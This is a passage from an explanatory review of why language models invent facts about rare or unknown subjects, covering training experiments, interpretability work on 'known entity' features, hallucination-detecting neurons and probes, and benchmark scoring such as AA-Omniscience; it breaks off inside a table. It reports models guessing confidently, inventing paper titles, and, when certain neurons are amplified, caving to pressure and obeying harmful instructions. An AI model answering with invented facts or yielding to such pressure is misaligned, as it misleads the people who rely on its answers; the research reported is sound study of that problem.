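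Models also learn facts about individuals rather late. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) followed models through training on invented biographies and found three phases. The models first learned which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common overall. Their accuracy then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After that, they learned which attributes belonged to which person.

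In these experiments, the models began making confident errors about people they had never read about at the same time as they began to learn about individuals. Before then, their predictions for these strangers matched the overall frequencies, as calibration requires. Afterward, they favored particular wrong answers for strangers, though with less confidence than they showed for people in the training text.

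### Different wordings

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether paraphrasing a fact in the training text, as opposed to repeating the same sentence, helps a model learn it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which adding paraphrases raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. Another team, led by Hoyeon Chang, found that paraphrases made factual learning worse.

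Lee and colleagues trace the conflict to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They took 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the model's original training text, and mixed them into further training. With small batches, repeating the original documents improved performance for about 20 readings, after which it fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 readings. Larger batches included more unrelated text in each step, which also prevented the sharp fall, and paraphrasing lost most of its advantage. Allen-Zhu and Li had used batches of 96 passages, and Chang's team had used batches of 2,048.

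Retelling the material in another genre helped more. The researchers had a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, and kept the total amount of relevant text equal. In a test that closely imitated pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters initially answered 34.3% of the factual multiple-choice questions correctly. After 100 training steps, it reached 37.2% with the original documents, 37.5% with paraphrases and 42.3% with the retellings alone. The retellings contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did, so copying phrases can't explain the advantage. Still, 42.3% is modest for a model that had just been trained on the material 100 times.

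### A fact learned in one direction

A model trained on 30 wordings of a fact may still fail to recall it in the opposite order if all the wordings present it in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others.

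When the description had come first in training, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for 50% of prompts containing the name, but never the right name for prompts containing the description. In those failures, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so there was no sign that the model had partly learned the answer. Models can easily reverse such a statement when it is in the context window, so the failure isn't one of logic.

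Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Presumably far more texts start from Cruise and mention his mother than the other way round.

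*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement, so the name "reversal curse" can be confusing. For example, "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Paris. A fair test asks for the proper inverse, such as "son of" for "mother of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial relations to separate word order from meaning, and found that models failed because of the order, not because they had failed to learn the inverse relation. Training on both orders almost removed the difference.

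Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on reversed text, with names kept intact, so that facts appeared in both orders. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. They note that without reversed text, the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because so many facts are rare. A fact that appears 20 times in one order may never appear in the order a question needs, so its total number of appearances can be misleading.

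### Teaching new facts to a trained model

Fine-tuning examples often contain facts missing from pretraining. Several researchers suspected that training a model to state such facts teaches it to make statements it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on one of Google's PaLM 2 models in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each set. The 36% of facts for which all 170 answers were wrong counted as unknown. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right.

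The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the fine-tuning examples, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did little harm. By 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts, and the unknown ones had made its answers to other questions less accurate.

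| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions: at the peak | All test questions: after 50 passes | Highly known questions: at the peak | Highly known questions: after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After the model had learned a full set of unknown facts, it got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula described the results well:

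accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has learned so far, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If the set is half known and half unknown facts and the model has learned all of it, the two effects nearly cancel. The harm was smaller but still present on questions about kinds of fact missing from the fine-tuning set. A follow-up, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found that even a few new facts can markedly increase hallucination if all the examples of that type of knowledge are new.

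These results could mean that the model learns a habit of making things up, but they could also mean that it simply forgets. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment with newer models and again saw accuracy on known facts fall by about 15 points. They then taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

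A million new names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4. Learning to answer without knowledge doesn't explain the damage, because codes would then have done as much harm as names. A shortage of storage doesn't explain it either, since the model learned equally many facts in both cases. With 10,000 facts, partly scrambled names did intermediate damage, and the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. When they added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself, the model still learned the new facts but lost only about 2 points.

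This is good evidence about why models lose facts. It is weaker evidence about how they answer questions about people they have never read about, because the test questions all concerned facts the model had learned earlier. The same training could still make a model less likely to answer "I don't know" about such people.

Training on new facts may disrupt a model's recall of old ones even if it doesn't learn the new ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning text reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the early drop.

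Varied wording also helps a model retain earlier facts as it learns new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts in sequence. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model could afterwards answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

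To find out whether the earlier or later lessons mattered, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, choosing repetitive or varied lessons separately for each part. The model correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact when the later lessons were repetitive, compared with 44–48% when they were varied. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. A model can still retain traces of a fact when it answers questions about it wrongly. In 54 cases where a repetitively trained model failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it.

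### What the control costs

In ordinary text, well-known facts appear more often than obscure ones, but also in more wordings and alongside more related facts. Comparing a chatbot's answers about celebrities and unknowns therefore can't isolate the effect of frequency. Lu and Zhang could isolate it because they assigned their invented people to the nine groups in rotation and drew every attribute independently. If their models recall people seen 64 times in training better than people seen eight times, the extra exposure is the cause.

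However, these experiments are far from commercial practice. Lu and Zhang used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained them on at most a billion tokens, and tested them with wording from the training text. Scale can change the result. Lee and colleagues found that retellings gave little benefit to a model with 1 billion parameters but a clear one at 7 billion, though their runs lasted only 100 training steps.

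Invented facts may also behave differently from real ones, which is why Gekhman and colleagues avoided them. Most of the facts in O'Neill and colleagues' study contradicted common knowledge, such as that a metal melts when it gets colder, and a model might forget those more easily than an ordinary birthday. Invented biographies with independent attributes isolate arbitrary facts well, but they can't show how models use the clues in real biographies, such as a surname that suggests a country.

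The tests also mostly counted every wrong answer as an error and used models that had not been trained to abstain. They can show which facts a model will lack, but not how often a chatbot that has learned to say "I don't know" would invent them. To study memory claims and self-explanations, researchers would have to control the record of the session or the inputs that might have influenced an answer, rather than the training text.

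## Measurements inside models when they know or do not know a name

Controlling the training text shows which facts a model could have learned, but not why it answers questions about other facts instead of abstaining. The model's output probabilities may not explain this either. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares predictions about the height of Mount Cook, a real mountain, and Mount Silverhorn, an invented one. The model predicts a specific height for both. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the possible next tokens, is 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the invented one, too close to tell them apart. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the calculations that lead to an answer and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

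### How researchers read and alter a model's activity

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information between token positions, then simple units called neurons process the information at each position. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each. Researchers can save the vectors and the neurons' activity at any point.

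The simplest way to use these numbers is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the answer from the model's internal activity. Researchers ask the model many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the labels. They usually score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

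Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by rewriting each vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, each a is the activity of the corresponding feature, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both inaccurate reconstructions and the number of active features, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. These labels are interpretations, and a feature labeled "unknown name" may also respond to other things.

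Probes and features can show that some internal activity accompanies errors, but not that it causes them. To test for causation, researchers change the activity directly. In steering, they replace the activity x with x + αd while the model is running, where α sets how strongly they push it in the direction d. If the model's answers change, and pushes of the same size in random directions don't have the same effect, the direction probably influences the answers.

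### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used these tools on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on many known names and few unknown ones, or the reverse, and chose those that separated the two groups most reliably across all four kinds of name.

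One of the chosen features was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller model. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction, it declined much less often than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline only slightly less often, but also made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

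The features came from the base model, before post-training, yet they affected whether the chat model abstained. This suggests that post-training used a signal that pretraining had already produced. The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. When the model recalls a fact about a known name, attention carries information from the name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name, even for known names.

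These effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The pushes were also very large, about twice as long as the vectors the researchers added them to.

### How a familiar name switches off abstention in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found similar features in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced how those features interact. They built a "replacement model" that imitates Claude's neurons using 30 million features. For a single prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by altering features in Claude itself.

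The main example is the name Michael Batkin, which belongs to no sports figure the model can identify. When Claude is only continuing text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a sensible prediction, since the next words are likely to name a sport. When a user asks Claude as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologizes and declines to answer.

The graph for the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sports make the name of a sport more probable, while a stronger pathway, through a group of "can't answer" features, makes an apology more probable. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features strengthen this default, and they also seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something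 suppresses them.

When Claude is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The sports pathway then determines Claude's answer, "Basketball".

This account also suggests how an error could arise. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, it declined. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, and Claude gave a plausible title from his field even though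 it couldn't produce a correct one.

| Question about | Usual response | Change to the features | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Stronger "known answer" and "known entity" | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weaker "known answer" | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Stronger "unknown name" | Does not decline |
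| A paper by Batson | Declines | Stronger "known answer" | An invented answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | A paper by other people | Much weaker "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the account. The third doesn't, since stronger "unknown name" features should have made Claude decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The graphs therefore show that such a mechanism can operate in Claude, but not how many of Claude's hallucinations it causes.

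### Recognizing a name without abstaining

A model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Probes read each model's activity before it began to answer. A familiarity probe fitted to one kind of name also worked on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Yet among 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom were invented, the models declined twice and hedged once.

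The Polish models seem to lack the link between unfamiliarity and abstention that post-training gave Claude, which shows why a successful probe is weak evidence of how a model will behave. The signal may simply reflect how much exposure the model has had to a name. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a sign of familiarity rather than truth, and argues that it should therefore grow steadily with a name's popularity.

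Whether a model abstains also depends on what the user asks about the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of question about invented subjects, so the right response was always to decline. When asked which constellation contains "Bolo-03459", one model answered "Scorpius". Models were more likely to invent answers when the relation between subject and answer was closer to linear, meaning, roughly, that a single linear formula can turn the model's vector for a subject into its vector for the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the models. This may be because such a formula gives some answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. Since all the subjects were fictitious, a switch that responded only to the name couldn't explain these differences.

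### Associations that override the right answer

The familiar-name account explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it gives one wrong answer rather than another. For well-known people, the wrong answer is often something the training text strongly associates with them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to say, wrongly, that he was born there. The same association would help it correctly answer where he taught law.

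Researchers asked two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the answer changed more than the average for correct answers, because this meant the model had relied heavily on the name. They classed all other errors as "unassociated". LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

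Probes on LLaMA distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but managed only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. The gap was wider for the probability the model gave to its answer, with AUROCs of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than guessing, for associated ones. So output probabilities can often help identify an answer that has little to do with the name, even though they failed for Mount Silverhorn.

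Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals show whether a model is recalling something, but not whether what it recalls is true. The cutoff between their two classes is somewhat arbitrary, and the way the classes are defined guarantees that attention to the name differs between them. But altering other parts of the computation, such as the vectors for the name, also affected correct answers and associated errors similarly.

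Associated errors were more common for popular subjects. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, the shares were 34% and 14%, so almost three in ten errors were of the kind that probes detect poorly. After being trained to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

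Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe hallucination as a contest between two pathways. An associative pathway relies on concepts that often occur together, and a contextual pathway combines the information in the prompt. In one example, the question is about the less well-known Elon Ganor, but "Elon" and "tech" together activate "Musk" so strongly that the model answers with Musk instead. In another, the prompt describes someone seeing a bass at a concert, and the model answers that the bass is a fish.

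Their method combines several existing techniques to produce a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength for each connection. From this they calculate

distributional semantics strength = strength of the correct contextual pathways ÷ strength of all active pathways

If the correct pathways have a total strength of 3 and the misleading ones a total of 1, the result is 0.75. The researchers track this number through the layers to find where a misleading association appears, where it overtakes the correct pathway, and a "commitment layer" after which they consider the error inevitable. In an example with the word "bank", the money meaning begins to compete with the river meaning at layer 15, and the model is committed to the error by layer 28.

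Models with a higher average strength hallucinated less, with a correlation of −0.863. To calculate the strength, the researchers must already know which pathway is correct, and they say that the pathways' strengths directly shape the probabilities of the answers. The strength therefore measures how strongly a model favors the correct answer just before it responds, which should correlate with how often it responds correctly. This makes the correlation weaker evidence than it may seem, and it doesn't show that strengthening the contextual pathway would prevent the error.

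The two accounts are compatible and mostly concern different steps. In the Karpathy example, a familiar name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, and an association with deep learning probably supplied the title. The accounts suggest different remedies when the correct information is in the prompt or the weights. The bass example has no unfamiliar name or missing fact, so the model should give more weight to the word "concert" rather than abstain. For a stranger's birthday, there is no correct pathway to strengthen, so only abstention or outside information can help.

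### Neurons and probes that predict errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a general sign of hallucination without starting from names. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, then kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of the answer. A classifier penalized for using many neurons then selected a small set that predicted errors. These "H-neurons" made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

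In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, classifiers using the H-neurons labeled 70–84% of new trivia answers correctly. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons labeled 56–68% correctly, so a weaker form of the signal seems to be widespread. The H-neuron classifiers, trained only on trivia, also labeled 66–76% of answers to biomedical questions correctly. On questions about invented things, such as who makes a nonexistent medicine, their accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama-3.3-70B to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons gave better results.

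Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They too could predict errors, but the selection of neurons depended partly on chance. Of the 22 neurons selected from Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier had not selected. Resampling the training questions changed the selection considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three sets. The neurons are better understood as a sample from a larger group that carries the signal than as the place where hallucination happens.

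Anyone using a detector as an alarm needs to know whether it works on questions unlike those in its training set. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this with five models and six subjects and found that neurons selected on one subject were of little use on the others. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, had more success with a probe that reads whole vectors. Before applying it, they subtract the part of the answer's vector that points in the same direction as the question's vector, which removes much of what depends on the subject matter.

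| Detector | Models | AUROC, same kind of questions as in training | AUROC, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen on trivia (Cavus and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.87 biomedical, 0.72 web searches |
| Neurons chosen on biomedical questions (Cavus and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | 0.97 | 0.63 trivia, 0.65 web searches |
| Neurons chosen on each of six subjects (Vaddi and Vaddi) | Five, 3–8 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.56 |
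| Older probe of the answer (Yao and colleagues) | Four, 2–30 billion parameters | 0.76–0.83 biomedical | 0.55–0.64, trained on general questions and tested on biomedical ones |
| Probe with the question's direction removed (Yao and colleagues) | The same four | 0.75–0.80 biomedical | 0.72–0.78, trained and tested in the same way |

Vaddi and Vaddi report the most pessimistic results, partly because they count any wrong answer as a hallucination. Their tasks include judging the mood of financial news and spotting security flaws in code, where a model can fail without inventing a fact, so it is unsurprising that neurons that predict one kind of mistake don't predict the other. Transfer between trivia and biomedicine is more relevant to rare facts, and those results depend heavily on the detector and its training questions.

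### Testing whether the neurons cause errors

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether H-neurons cause hallucinations by setting their activity to zero in three models, using 200 questions from each subject. The error rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activity had no significant effect either.

Cavus and colleagues found an effect, but silencing the neurons lowered accuracy. Gemma's score on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the medical model's score on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers didn't reproduce the effect. The researchers counted abstentions as wrong, so the lower scores could mean that the models declined to answer more often, which could be an improvement, or that they became slightly worse at recalling facts. The researchers didn't check whether silencing the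 neurons harmed other abilities.

When Gao and colleagues increased the activity of H-neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers under pressure and obey harmful instructions. Accepting false premises comes closest to inventing facts, since it includes describing the feathers of cats. The researchers suggest that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that answering an unanswerable question is one form of it. This plausibly links the neurons to the incentive to guess, but the researchers also report that simply turning them up or down isn't enough to control hallucination.

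The familiar-name features have stronger causal support, because changing them made models decline questions they would otherwise have answered and answer ones they would have declined. But the main steering test by Ferrando and colleagues used only 100 questions, and their three models had at most 9 billion parameters. The published interventions in Claude cover only four people and one model, released in October 2024. These experiments don't show how often the mechanism operates when people ask ordinary questions, or whether the larger models of 2026 work the same way.

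The steering tests on Gemma were only in English. A follow-up posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found related features shared across languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering also worked on that false answer.

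## Question tests of rare facts

A question test needs only a model's answers, so researchers can ask any chatbot about thousands of facts and count the mistakes, whereas steering experiments cover a handful of names and require access to the model's weights. The results of a question test depend heavily on which questions researchers choose and how they score wrong answers.

### From obscure subjects to hard questions

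Early tests sorted questions by how well known their subjects were. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions drawn from the Wikidata database, and measured popularity by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Models did much worse on obscure subjects than on popular ones, and larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on the popular subjects.

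*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divided 18,000 questions into a popular "head", a middling "torso" and an obscure "tail". GPT-4, the best model tested, answered about 40% of the head questions correctly but only 19% of the tail questions. The paper let models reply "unsure" and defined the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly.

OpenAI's SimpleQA selects questions by difficulty instead of ranking facts by popularity. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) had people write questions with one short, checkable answer, and kept those that existing models sometimes got wrong. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered only 38% correctly. Selecting for difficulty keeps a test useful as models improve, but it doesn't measure how rare the facts are.

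### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience applies the same idea to professional knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) wanted fields where work depends on precise facts. Together, these fields account for 44% of US wages.

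An automated agent writes the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revises or discards the faulty ones. For example, it found "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" too vague and narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests familiarity with a web page rather than with Python. The agent also tries the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set is difficult.

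The models get no documents or search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The test therefore measures how often models guess after being asked not to. A chatbot without this instruction may well guess more.

Another language model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct because it lacks the required decimal place, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the tested model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

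In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader and warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

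### Why the scores disagree

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. Artificial Analysis reports three scores:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. *Head-to-Tail* used the same name for wrong answers as a share of all questions.

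The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so guessing pays only above 50% confidence.

These hypothetical results for 1,000 questions, with no partially correct answers, show how far the scores can diverge. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all the answers a user receives.

| Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
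|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 150 | 70% | 50% | 55 | 17.6% |
| 400 | 24 | 576 | 40% | 4% | 37.6 | 5.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 | none given |

The first model has the better accuracy and net score, and it gives 300 more right answers. The second has a far lower hallucination rate, and its answers are more reliable. Someone who can't check any answers may therefore prefer the second, although the first may be better for someone who can check them all. The hallucination rate exaggerates the difference in reliability. The first model's rate is more than twelve times as high, but its answers are only about three times as likely to be wrong.

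The leading models of late 2026 differ in much the same way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. By the formulas, it must have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, or between about 51% and 63% allowing for rounding in the published scores. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high one, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

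LFM3-1.7B is next, with a hallucination rate of 8%. Its name suggests it has 1.7 billion parameters, which would make it tiny by current standards. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models with public weights, so LFM3-1.7B probably answers few questions correctly and abstains on most. A low hallucination rate is some evidence that a model abstains when it should, but not that it can answer many questions correctly.

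The score for Fable 5.2 is labelled "default fallback". When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system could pass messages it had flagged for safety to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's tests, mostly on scientific questions. Some answers credited to Fable 5.2 may therefore also come from another model.

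More guessing can also offset a gain in knowledge. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%). The formulas give both models a net score of about 43.4, because Fable 5.1 knew or guessed more right answers but also gave more wrong ones.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model learns more and makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. Its rate is 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of those 9, its rate rises to 12 ÷ (12 + 8), or 60%.

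Learning a fact can therefore lower a model's score in the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model in the example would get 10.04 points from these two parts before learning the extra fact and 10.00 afterward.

Models have nonetheless improved a great deal since the test began. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that abstained from every question would therefore have come fourth, scoring zero.

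Google's models changed the most in their willingness to guess. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of the test. The two Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4% on the second. The exact difference is unreliable because the questions changed, but that could hardly explain such a large drop. Capable models evidently don't have to hallucinate at high rates.

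### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

These scores don't show why a model got a question wrong. It might never have learned the fact, or it might have stored the fact but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion tried to distinguish these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). Their method uses only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are private.

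One test uses 2,150 facts collected from Wikipedia articles, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the part of the fact that comes later in the article's text, here the club, and a reverse question asks for the part that comes first, here the band.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words. In one task, the model continues the text. In another, it answers a question that replaces the last, unfinished sentence. Both tasks imitate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training.

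To test whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the article: two direct and two reverse, each pair in two different wordings. The model answers every question eight times, and g is the share of its right answers among those that the grader could mark right or wrong. Then

stored: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the article's text

known: g > 0.5 on all four questions that don't

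The researchers test storage with reasoning switched off, because a model that writes out intermediate steps might work out an answer it hadn't stored. They test recall both with and without reasoning.

Of the 13 models, the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but failures to recall stored facts became more common.

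Rarity affected recall much more than storage. The researchers compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
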